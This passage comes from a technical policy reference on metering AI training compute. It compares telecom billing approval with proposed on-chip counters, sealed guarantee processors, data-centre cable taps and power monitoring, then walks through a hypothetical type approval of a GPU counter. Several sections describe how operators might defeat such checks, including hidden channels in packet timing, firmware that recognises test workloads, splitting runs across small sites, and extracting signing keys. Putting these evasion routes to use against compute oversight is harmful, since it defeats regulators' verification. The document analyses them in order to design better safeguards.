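| Quantity | Ofcom, Britain | TRAI, India | NIST, ride apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | ±0.004% | +0.004% to −0.1% | none |
| Duration | ±1 second or ±0.01% | ±1 second, or +0.01% to −0.02% | ±5 seconds or ±0.5% |
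| Data volume | ±100 kB or ±0.01% | ±100 kB or ±0.01% (2023 draft) | none |
| Distance | none | none | ±2.5% |

Where a cell gives two limits, the less strict one applies. The limit for counted events, 0.004% or one error in 25,000, is far tighter than any limit for an electricity meter, and nobody ever needed a physical standard for a telephone call.

In Britain, approval covers a provider's whole billing system instead of a single device. According to Ofcom's *Metering and billing* (2023), approval is compulsory for providers with a relevant turnover above £55 million. The provider chooses an independent approval body appointed by Ofcom, describes the system and its risks from the network to the bill, and proposes how it will measure errors. The approval body then examines the design, the working procedures and normally 12 months of results, although six months can be enough for a first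 approval. It continues to receive results every month and must reassess the system before renewing a certificate, which lasts at most three years. For example, TÜV SÜD (2023) approved a KCOM billing system in December 2023, and the certificate expires in November 2026.

Providers may change an approved system, but they must analyse the risk of each planned change and update their measurements if necessary. This rule would suit a fleet of AI chips better than the ten-year certificate for a meter's design. Operators constantly add chips and change software, and errors can arise on any chip or in the software that adds up the readings.

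India relies more on outside auditors, whom providers pay and choose from the regulator's panel. Under the 2006 rules as amended in 2013, an auditor could serve a provider for at most two years in a row and could not have done other business with it in the previous year. The auditor examined a month of call records each quarter and reported the results of test calls, the telephone equivalent of a known workload. TRAI also allowed the whole system to overcharge at most one chargeable event in 25,000 and undercharge at most one in 1,000.

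New Indian rules followed in September 2023, and Fox Mandal's *Telcos to Refund Overcharged Amount to Consumers* gave their start date as 1 April 2024. *TRAI releases Quality of Service Code of Practice for Metering and Billing* explains that auditors now check each service area once a year instead of four times. Business Standard reported that providers must refund overcharges within three months of the audit results and face penalties of up to five million rupees for each missing report.

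The American ride code comes closest to testing a digital quantity against a physical one. An inspector drives a vehicle over a course of at least a mile, measured with a traceable standard, and compares the distance with the passenger's receipt. Without such a course, the inspector can attach a calibrated measuring wheel and drive anywhere, but the tolerance widens by twice the wheel's standard deviation. If a result is outside the limits, the inspector repeats the test at least three times in the same place to check whether the results are consistent. To show that the whole system is at fault, the inspector needs at least three more tests with different lengths, places or conditions.

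The inspector can test a representative sample of drivers' phones rather than every one. During type evaluation, the route may include tunnels and tall buildings that interfere with the satellite signal. The company must log any change to its code that affects measurement, and explain logged changes within two business days if an official asks.

### What telephone bills have that training runs lack

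Telephone customers usually know roughly which calls they made and can complain about a wrong bill. Ofcom requires providers to investigate these complaints and look for the cause of each confirmed overcharge. No customer receives an itemised bill for a training run, and most of the people who could notice a wrong figure work for the developer.

A telephone company gains by counting too much, whereas an AI developer near a compute threshold gains by counting too little. Ofcom therefore requires telephone companies to prevent overcharging for retail services but makes preventing undercharging voluntary. India's limit for undercounting is 25 times as wide as its limit for overcounting. Ofcom's rule for wholesale services is a better precedent for compute meters. It also requires companies to prevent under-recording, partly because resellers lose money when records go missing. The error limit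 for compute meters should perhaps be tighter for undercounting than for overcounting.

Tight accuracy limits can also be unrealistic for very large volumes. Ofcom's *Review of the Metering and Billing Direction* describes a consultation, closed in April 2013, on removing the limits for businesses that spent more than £50,000 a year on telecoms. Providers and approval bodies had said that the volume of traffic made it impossible to meet these limits or those for wholesale services, but the current direction contains wholesale limits. Even a large company makes few calls compared with 10²⁵ operations, which no system could record one by one. A compute meter can store only totals, so an auditor could not check a single operation the way they can check a call.

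The ride code is a detailed and good example of a test method, but it is not an example of a working approval scheme. The National Conference on Weights and Measures adopted it in July 2017, and NIST reported that California was already using it in tentative form. Nine years later, the 2026 handbook still classes it as a tentative code that is "not intended to be enforced", and the working group has not yet confirmed the tolerances with performance data.

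A ride inspector can also measure the distance without the company knowing, because anyone can order a ride. A chip inspector would need the developer's cooperation to run a known workload on its chips, and software can easily recognise a large multiplication with a published size.

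## Designs for trusted compute meters in and around AI chips

The company that runs a data centre controls the servers and driver software through which anyone reads a chip's counters. A trusted compute meter must give correct readings even if that company would prefer lower ones. Engineers have proposed putting the meter inside the chip, in a sealed enclosure around it, or on the data centre's cables and power supply.

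### Security features in current chips

The on-chip designs would build on features that data-centre chips already have. With secure boot, a chip runs firmware only if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer, so an operator cannot simply load an altered version. The manufacturer also gives each chip its own private key, which the chip uses to sign hashes of its firmware and configuration for remote attestation.

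Nvidia offers such checks through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service announced in December 2025. Software on the customer's server requests the evidence from the chip, which signs it. An Nvidia service then compares the signed evidence with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware. Nvidia runs the check daily or on demand, but only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Intel has its own attestation service, which also supports Nvidia's older H100.

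Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how hard each chip is working, including utilisation and memory bandwidth. A program on the customer's own server gathers and sends these usage figures. Nvidia describes signatures for the integrity evidence but not for the usage figures. It publishes the program's source code so that customers can check what the program collects, but a dishonest customer could use that code to build a version that reports less.

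Even if the chip signed its own operation count, the signature would prove the count's origin but not its accuracy, as with a signed meter reading. If the firmware assumed the wrong block size for matrix instructions and recorded half the real operations, the chip would sign the wrong total with its genuine key. Attestation would also succeed, because the firmware would be exactly what the manufacturer released. Someone would have to examine the firmware or run a known workload to find the mistake. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have also defeated some attestation systems.

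### Counting inside the chip

The cheapest design uses the performance counters that chips already contain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware, including this one, which comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power. A chip maker could add logic that stops the chip when a counter reaches a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest design against someone determined to cheat, because the counters are accessible through firmware.

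Another 2024 report, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a security module on each chip. The module would let the chip run at full performance only if its firmware was up to date and, where the rules require an operating licence, it had a valid one.

The engineer James Petrie has proposed spreading this function across the chip in thousands of small security blocks. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes, like the credit in a prepayment electricity meter. When the allowance runs out, the block disables some essential logic until it receives a new signed licence. The public key for checking licences is in memory that nobody can rewrite, and the licence issuer keeps the private key.

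Ansari puts each block at under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need under 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks to get full use of the chip, but no single sealed boundary protects them. The licence key is a greater concern, since anyone who stole it could issue unlimited allowances to every chip. An inspector would learn an upper limit on use from the licences issued, without taking a reading from the chip.

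Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed inspecting snapshots of neural network weights instead of counting operations. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could train on a large stock of untracked chips.

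Shavit's scheme links a chip's work to a particular model, which a counter cannot do. The inspector can then calculate the compute from a training record supported by the snapshots. But someone has to check that the claimed training produces the saved weights, and Shavit's version of that problem, known as proof of learning, still needed research.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, put the AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) places this processor between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all instructions and data going in or out, as well as part of the chip's internal state, so it could count operations without relying on the AI chip's own counters. One guarantee processor may manage several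 chips, and Ansari notes that the design should avoid counting the same operation twice.

The guarantee processor would encrypt and authenticate its output for a chosen recipient, such as the chip's owner or a regulator. A regulator could receive a signed total without seeing the model's weights or training data. The processor could also enforce rules on what the chip may do, but this is optional in the design.

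*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes keeping the processor and enclosure separate so that different parties can design and make them. This could help two governments that do not trust each other's manufacturers. The processor should also be open to audit by people who trust neither its designer nor its maker. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing it on an open-source security design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. An examiner could then read the design, but would still have to confirm that the chip in the enclosure matched it.

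All the AI chip's traffic passes through the guarantee processor, and an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, so a slow guarantee processor would slow training. According to Ansari, nobody has published how much performance would be lost. Repairs are also a problem, because opening the enclosure to replace a faulty part would destroy the evidence that nobody had tampered with it.

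### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes separate devices to avoid the security problems of on-chip meters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies one for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It records a hash of all the data that enter or leave, rather than a count of operations, and gives the inspector this hash while the operator keeps the data.

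The inspector can later pick a hash and demand the matching data. A separate, secured computing facility repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same output, without showing the inspector the unencrypted data. If the operator secretly trained a model, it would have to send the weights out through a cable on which it must account for every byte.

The operator could try to hide data in details that the hash does not cover, such as the exact timing of packets or the free fields in their headers. The device therefore resends each packet with new timing and replaces the free fields with random values. The two sides generate these values jointly through a coin-flip protocol, so neither can choose them. A passive optical splitter on the line to the inspector gives the operator a copy of everything sent, so the operator can check that only correct hashes leave. The device contains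 no processor that both sides must trust.

Small leaks matter because someone could steal or smuggle out a whole model through one. A model with 671 billion 8-bit parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3, contains about 5.4 × 10¹² bits. Copying it out would take under a minute through a 100-gigabit-per-second link and about two months through a hidden channel of one megabit per second.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find misreporting with 96% probability. But a single copy of that model is only about 0.0007% of the data that a fully used 100-gigabit link carries in 90 days. If false records made up the same share, 3,200 checks would catch them only about 2% of the time. The inspector would need more than 400,000 random checks to reach a 95% chance, or a good way to choose suspicious records. The operator would also have to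 store about 97 petabytes for that one link.

The design assumes that guards or cameras prevent anyone from adding another connection. It also does little to stop people from hiding messages in free-form input, such as customers' prompts. An undeclared training run could go unnoticed as long as its results stayed inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues plan further taps on the internal network, where chips exchange the numbers used in training.

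### Power and timing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes a way to detect whether an operator has left work out of its declaration. Secured chips first rerun samples of the declared work to check whether the declarations are accurate. The inspector then compares the sum of the declared work with a total estimated from power meters or other sensors.

In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed would occupy about 3,250 of the chips for 90 days. If the operator declared those chips idle, the power meter would show about 2.3 megawatts more than expected, roughly a third of what all the chips can draw. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same excess would be only 3.3%. To detect it, the inspector would have to predict the power needed for all the declared work more accurately than that, which is much harder.

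Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Software that also used network and processor data identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody had tested it systematically against operators who disguised their work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring all known facilities except those too small for a large training run. It also warns that a cheater might spread the training over many sites. Inspectors could then miss the run if they excluded each small site separately.

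*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tested another way to infer a chip's use from outside, for cases where nobody can trust the chip's own monitoring. Its four measurements use step-by-step calculations, memory-intensive tasks, matrix multiplications, and checks on what is stored in the chip's memory. A chip busy with other work should respond differently from an idle one. The experiments are useful evidence that timing reflects activity, but inferring whether a chip is busy does not establish how many operations it performed.

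### Who holds the keys, and what exists

| Design | Where the record is | Who holds the keys | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | Registers on the chip | The counts have no signature | Counters for debugging |
| Small security blocks | Remaining allowance in each block | The licence issuer holds the private key | Paper design |
| Weight snapshots | Saved by the chip, with training records kept by the developer | Each chip would need a key to identify its snapshots | Paper design |
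| Guarantee processor | In the enclosure or with the recipient | The processor holds its signing key | Paper design |
| Cable tap | Hashes with the inspector, data with the operator | Neither side has to trust a key held by the other | Detailed specification |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia's cloud service | Each chip holds a key that Nvidia certifies | Service in use |

In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its key, supplies the reference values and decides whether the evidence passes. A regulator using the result would have to trust Nvidia at every step. An independent body could take over the checking without changing the chip, but replacing Nvidia's keys would probably require a different manufacturing process.

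*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual and lists FLOP accounting among their possible uses. Ansari likewise reports no working prototype of an on-chip compute meter. According to Ansari, the CNAS report estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. If they started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing will by then be spread over more companies and countries, which would make a common requirement harder to impose.

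Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device for the cable tap to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus a fairly modest amount for parts. This is encouraging, but the estimate leaves out the guarded site and the facility that repeats the calculations, which a working scheme would also need.

Ansari suggests using existing counters first for domestic rules, where operators cooperate, and developing sealed enclosures for cases that need more assurance. The first step would at least give regulators practical experience with the counts. It would be a mistake to use those counts as independent evidence against an operator with a strong reason to cheat.

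### Objections from chip makers and security researchers

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later replied that Nvidia representatives had told him they could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

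Nvidia has since settled much of this dispute by requiring some customers to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must provide location information through the tool for US government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. The industry's objection is stronger against compute meters, because nobody has a comparable product for counting operations.

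Chip makers also object to anything that could let an outsider disable a customer's hardware. When it introduced the monitoring service, Nvidia stressed that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. The licence blocks raise this concern because anyone who controlled the licences could shut down the chips. A meter that only reports its count would not give anyone that power, although its communication link would still need protection.

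Security researchers doubt that two hostile parties can both trust one chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single verification technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker might alter individual transistors during manufacture or put a different piece of silicon in the package, and no software update could fix either.

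Cankaya and colleagues respond by removing the need for a jointly trusted processor. Ansari instead argues for hardware that reveals tampering, like the equipment nuclear inspectors use, because perfect protection is unrealistic. Like the seals on electricity meters, such hardware works only if someone inspects it in time. It does not help against a fault the manufacturer introduced before sealing.

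### What American law would require

Representatives introduced the US Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By July, Senate leaders were preparing to include it in their version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose agreement was needed accepted the Act's inclusion in the final bill. Congress still had to publish and pass that bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

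The act is meant to detect smuggling. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out a version that would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. The term is broad enough to include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements from a reliable company that it still controls all the chips
- location checks through a trusted server
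- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce finds reliable.

None of these designs measures how much computation a chip does. For a location check, a server sends the chip a message and times the answer. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 km away. The operator can delay the answer but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip could pass this check whether it was idle or training a very large model.

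The text does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, to require hardware changes for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, where American developers do much of their training. The Secretary would have to study stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment and could require them up to two years after that. These mechanisms might conceivably include a record of use, but their stated purposes concern diversion and export control.

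An earlier version of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required a mechanism that "permits location verification". Under the 2026 text, a site inventory could be enough. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections give operators time to move chips, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The case of the fuel dispensers in Lucknow supports this point, because staff there could switch off the cheating chip before an inspector tested the pump.

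In November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule limiting computing capacity, to stop companies from renting abroad the chips that they may not import (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence if they know that their chips will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Companies already providing such access have 90 days to obtain a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

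A chip's processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 chips, close to the 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

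*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that international agreements could limit either speed or total operations. A limit on speed is easier to enforce, because an inspector can count chips instead of operations. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that does not require a meter, but under which exporters should keep records of data centres' checks on their customers and who owns those customers.

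Nvidia's own requirement is also about location and identity. Earlier in November, it applied only to Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The wider requirement adds physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

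Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a check before each chip could connect. That bill would be closer to the CNAS and Petrie designs, but a yes-or-no licence check still wouldn't record how much a chip had computed.

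## Taking a chip counter through the meter approval procedure

The examination below is hypothetical and is this reference's own analysis. It assumes that lawmakers have added an annex on compute meters to the Measuring Instruments Directive and that a chip maker has applied for approval of a data-centre GPU with an operation counter.

The GPU has the same peak speeds as an H100. A register counts the instructions that the GPU's matrix units complete. Firmware on the chip converts this count into operations and keeps a running total. The driver on the server reads the total and passes it to reporting software, which adds up the totals of all the developer's chips and sends the sum to a regulator.

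### What the counter would measure

The legal figure for training compute depends on which jobs count toward it, and a chip does not record that. The examiner can certify only a narrower quantity, the number of operations the chip's matrix units execute, totaled separately for each number format. This total includes padding and recomputation, as well as multiplications by zero unless the chip skips them.

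This count can differ greatly from the legal figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. That 50% excess is high, since recomputing every forward multiplication once adds only a third, but even a third is far more than any sensible permissible error.

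Gas billing has a similar gap, because the meter measures volume and a separate device converts it into energy using properties of the gas that instruments can measure. Converting executed operations to legal operations, however, depends on job records that the developer writes. The duty to define a measurand therefore needs adapting, and the conversion has no real counterpart in meter approval.

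WELMEC's rules for the register of an electricity meter apply to the chip counter as written. Nobody may reset the total during use, and it must not return to its initial value within 4,000 hours at full load. At its peak 8-bit speed, the GPU would perform about 2.8 × 10²² operations in that time. A 64-bit register that counted single operations would overflow after 2.6 hours, so the firmware should keep the total in billions of operations. The compute used by a training run is the reading at the end minus the reading at the start.

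### Drawing the legally relevant boundary

The test for legal relevance applies to a chip counter as written. The examiner follows the measurement chain from the matrix units to the figure the regulator reads. The register, the conversion firmware, the memory that holds the total and the boot code that starts the firmware are all legally relevant.

Whether the driver is legally relevant depends on whether the chip signs its total. If it doesn't, the driver and the server's operating system can both change the total, so both are legally relevant, even though the operator controls them and updates them often. The examiner should therefore require the chip to sign the total, together with its own identity and a random number from the regulator. A hostile driver could then withhold the total but not alter it, so the driver need not be treated as legally relevant as long as the regulator treats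 a missing total as a breach.

The reporting software also affects the result, since it could leave out some chips. The simplest remedy is to add up the total on the regulator's computer. The 2026 amendment is a partial precedent because it lets gas and electricity meters use a remote display if the result remains traceable to the meter.

Vehicle chargers have such a boundary. LegalEVcharge, a joint project of European metrology institutes, treats the electricity meter as the "legal metrology core" of a charging station. In the GPU, the core would be the counter and a small part of the firmware. If the same firmware module also manages power and memory, the maker could not change those functions without changing the approved software. The separation rule applies as written, but a chip maker would have to design the chip to meet it, because existing counters are only debugging aids.

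### The six assets

| Asset | In the GPU | How the meter rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Boot code, counting firmware and signing routine | As written |
| Parameters | Operations per matrix instruction, for each block size and number format | As written, since these are the chip's calibration factors |
| Measurement data | Register values before conversion | As written |
| Measurement result | Signed total for each number format | Needs adapting, because the figure that matters is a sum over many chips |
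| Evidence of an intervention | Log of firmware changes and of any stop or reset of the counter | As written |
| Inscriptions | Type, certificate number and CE mark | Needs adapting, because a heat sink covers the chip and an inspector would read them electronically |

WELMEC points out that protecting one asset usually creates others. Here the signature protects the result, so the signing key becomes an asset too.

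The list of all the developer's chips is just as important, but it has no counterpart among the six assets because it belongs to no single instrument. A utility knows which buildings it supplies, but no authority has a comparable list of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Certified counters on all the traced chips would still miss any work done on the other 4.5 million.

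### Applying the attack vectors

Most of the 13 generic attack vectors apply directly to a chip counter. The examiner would check, for example, that nobody can load an older firmware version at start-up (IIB1), reach the counter through a debugging port (III2) or resend an old signed total (IIT1).

To guard against misuse of the operating system (IIA1), WELMEC has the examiner of an ordinary instrument check that outsiders cannot get into the administrator account. A chip counter needs a different approach because the data centre's operator is the administrator. The counter must remain secure even against someone who controls the whole server.

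The table scores two attacks with WELMEC's method. The points are assumptions for an operator who owns the chips.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an ordinary debugging counter through the driver | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Extract the signing key from a chip designed to protect it | 10 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 38 | 1 |

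A debugging counter with a risk of 5 would be acceptable only in class A, and WELMEC does not expect to assign any instrument to that class. The protected key is acceptable in every class.

The score of 38 is less reassuring than it looks, because WELMEC gives every attack above 24 points the lowest probability. An attack that takes more than six months and needs experts in several fields scores 27, even if everything else about it is easy. Few fuel retailers would attempt one, but it could cost little compared with an AI training run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP that takes 7 million H100-hours would cost €14 million at an assumed €2 an hour. Five specialists working for six months, at an assumed €200,000 a year each, would cost €500,000, or less than 4% of that, and a state could spend far more.

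WELMEC's motivation score does not solve this problem, because its highest class starts, as a rule of thumb, at a benefit the attacker could live on. The impact factor also needs to change to a constant 1 for compute meters, because a single false result could determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

Giving each chip its own key limits what an operator can gain by attacking individual chips. To hide 10% of the work of 10,000 equally busy chips, the operator would have to extract about 1,000 keys and report zero for each of those chips. Stealing the manufacturer's firmware-signing key would be much more efficient, because it would let the operator load false counting software on all 10,000. The examiner should therefore inspect how the manufacturer stores that key, even though the key is not in the instrument.

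### Choosing a risk class

A chip counter would need class E, in which the examiner must receive the source code of the instrument and of the facility that checks it for changes. Class C, the class for electricity meters, is too weak here, and even class D does not require the examiner to read source code. Class F would forbid all legally non-relevant software, which is unrealistic for a GPU.

The definition of class E applies as written, but WELMEC's specific requirements for electricity meters cover only classes B to D. Someone would have to write the class E requirements for a compute meter.

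Reading the firmware is also not enough, because the counter itself is a circuit. An examiner who read every program might still have missed the double counting on Intel's Sandy Bridge processors. The rule on source code also needs to cover the design files for the counter and its connections to the matrix units. These files describe a small part of the chip, but they would reveal a good deal about how the matrix units work, so manufacturers would probably resist sharing them.

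### Setting a permissible error

An electricity meter's rated operating conditions are mainly ranges of voltage, frequency and temperature. These hardly affect a digital count as long as the chip works. The important influence quantity for a chip counter is the workload, meaning the matrix sizes, number formats and memory delays of the running program. The rule on rated conditions therefore needs adapting.

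Reasonable provisional limits would be +2% and −0.5% for every workload within the rated conditions. India's telephone rules are a precedent for unequal limits. If the legal threshold of 10²⁵ applied to executed operations, a regulator could require notification from a reading of 9.95 × 10²⁴. Every run of 10²⁵ or more would then require notification, and only developers with runs between about 9.75 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ might have to notify unnecessarily. The limits could become much tighter once laboratories had tested some counters, because a constant error in a digital counter is a wrong parameter that the manufacturer can correct.

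For an electricity meter of any size, the limit for brief disturbances equals the energy used in 3.6 seconds at full load. WELMEC requires the meter to back up its data often enough to stay within that limit. The same rule would work for the GPU. To hide 1% of the work by cutting the power just before a backup, an operator would have to cut it every six minutes. Restarting the chips and reloading the model would probably take more computing time than each cut hid.

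### Specifying test workloads

The examiner runs known workloads on the GPU and compares the increase in its total with the expected number.

| Test | Workload | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matrices of random size that fill whole blocks, in every number format | 2mnk for each multiplication |
| Padding | A matrix of 130 rows on a chip with blocks of 128 | The total for 256 rows |
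| Zeros | Half the weights are zero, with skipping on and then off | Half the total, then the full total |
| Memory delay | The same multiplication with slower data | No change |
| Sharing | Two customers' jobs on one chip | The sum of both |
| No load | Power on but no job | No increase |
| Training | A short training run with recomputation | The total from an independent simulation |

The no-load test comes from electricity meters. The directive has no equivalent of the other tests, but they serve the same purpose as its tests at different currents and temperatures.

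Finding the true value is easier than for water or gas, because the examiner needs no calibrated reference meter. The accuracy test multiplies matrices that fill whole blocks, because the number of operations is then known exactly. With other sizes, the examiner would have to rely on the manufacturer's description of the padding, which could be wrong.

The examiner should choose the matrix sizes only after the manufacturer has submitted the final firmware. Otherwise the manufacturer could write firmware that recognises the test, as Volkswagen did with its engine software. For gas meters, WELMEC allows a test mode that speeds up slow tests, but the meter must use the same registers and software parts in that mode as in normal operation. A GPU performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so its counter needs no such mode, and the annex could forbid one.

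Even a good list would miss some faults. No standard test included the steep current pulses used at Twente, and an unusual mixture of programs could have a similar effect on a counter. The examiner could add sections of real training programs and replace them every year.

### Seals, updates and re-verification

The chip's package works as a seal, because few people could open it without leaving damage. But nobody will look for that damage on thousands of chips covered by heat sinks. The rule on physical seals therefore needs adapting, and inspectors would rely mainly on the signed log. In the American system, the GPU would belong to Category 3, which requires an event logger.

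The log can follow the meter rules as written, but it should also record the running total at each change so that an inspector can tell how much work the chip did under each version.

A traced update is suitable for most of the firmware. But an update that changes the number of operations per matrix instruction changes a calibration factor, so the chip needs a new verification. The matrix units must also stay locked until the counting firmware is running, because otherwise every update would create a period of unmeasured computing.

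If a manufacturer released six firmware versions a year and all the firmware were legally relevant, it might need six additions to its certificate for each type of chip. If the counting module were well separated from the rest of the firmware, it would need an addition only when that module changed. Urgent security fixes to the module would still be difficult. The examiner could check the corrected code within days, add a second signature and complete the tests later, though meter approval has no close equivalent to this.

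Chips are much easier than household meters to re-verify remotely, because a regulator can send a chip a known multiplication over the internet, whereas testing a water meter requires passing a known quantity of water through it. The chip signs its total before and after the multiplication, so the regulator can check its accuracy along with the usual checks of identity and integrity. OIML's rules on remote verification apply almost as written. A sensible schedule would be to check the chip before and after each large training run, and after every change to the counting module.

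New chips also have to match the approved type. *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2021) notes that sampling errors can make a producer discard up to 5% of its instruments, and that the cost varies greatly with their value. It argues for adapting sampling plans to the possible harm instead of using one table for every instrument. A lot of 10,000 GPUs at an assumed €25,000 each is worth €250 million, so a manufacturer would not want its acceptance to depend on a sample. The manufacturer could choose module D, or have every chip run the accuracy test in the factory.

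### Who wants the reading to be correct

| Measurement | Who gains from a low reading | Who gains from a high reading | Who might notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | Customer | Utility | Both |
| Fuel dispenser | Driver | Station | Station, and sometimes the driver |
| Exhaust test at a garage | Car owner | Usually nobody present | Authority |
| Compute under an AI law | Developer | Usually nobody | Regulator |
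| Compute under a treaty | The state that declares it | Rival state | Rival state |

A buyer and a seller check each other without help from the state. The directive supports this by requiring instruments used for direct sales to show the result to both parties. An AI law doesn't create two parties who check each other this way, so a count that is too low could go unnoticed for years.

A chip counter could still be approved even if only the regulator wants an accurate count. Legal metrology has long covered measurements for taxes, where only the state may want a full count. The directive also covers exhaust gas analysers, even though the car owner wants to pass the test and the garage wants to please the owner. But the regulator must then pay for all the checking that a customer would otherwise do for free.

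Rented chips are a partial exception. A cloud provider that bills by the chip-hour loses money if it records too few hours, and its customer will object if it records too many. Ansari rates such billing records as usable now, but each provider's records cover only its own chips, not those that developers own. A regulator could compare the billing records with the signed counts. If a chip's signed count showed very little work during 1,000 hours that a developer had paid for, an inspector would have a good reason to visit.

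The potential cheaters also differ between fuel pumps and AI chips. In Lucknow, cheating cost a fuel station about 40,000 rupees per pump. For AI chips, Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary: commercial companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. A company that broke a seal would risk fines and might have employees willing to report it, so Class E seems a reasonable level of protection against companies.

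Cheating by a state is a different kind of problem from cheating by a company, because meter law relies on inspectors, police and courts, and under a treaty these would belong to the party whose compute the meter counts. That state could refuse entry or order a domestic chip maker to sign false firmware. Type approval has no counterpart to this. The rival state would at least watch the readings closely, whereas a domestic regulator can't expect anyone to do so.

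Design errors are a danger as well as cheats, because a single error would affect every chip of a type. Approval is valuable here because one careful examination can remove the error from all of them. But if the examiner misses it, a false figure will have official approval. The authority should therefore keep testing approved types, with new workloads each time.

### Three ways to use the procedure

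A regulator could certify the counter on the chip. Nobody appears to have proposed doing this through type approval under metrology law, but Ansari favours adapting existing counters for domestic rules where providers cooperate. The best argument for certification is that the counter measures operations directly, whereas every other method infers them. The counter also adds little hardware, one examination covers a whole type, and remote tests can continue throughout the chip's life. An honest developer near a threshold would get a far better figure than a 30% estimate. But a debugging counter would fail the examination, so the scheme has to wait for new chips, and millions of existing chips would have no approved counter.

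Alternatively, it could certify a separate meter and leave the chip alone. LegalEVcharge takes this approach to charging stations, where its documents follow the directive "as far as the meter itself is concerned". It does not discuss compute, but its guiding principle is that legal requirements should be as light as possible while still achieving their purpose. That is a reason not to examine a whole GPU if a smaller device will do. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure would be such a device, though it has no working prototype. Its designers would build it to measure, and it could perhaps stay the same while the GPU beside it changed every year.

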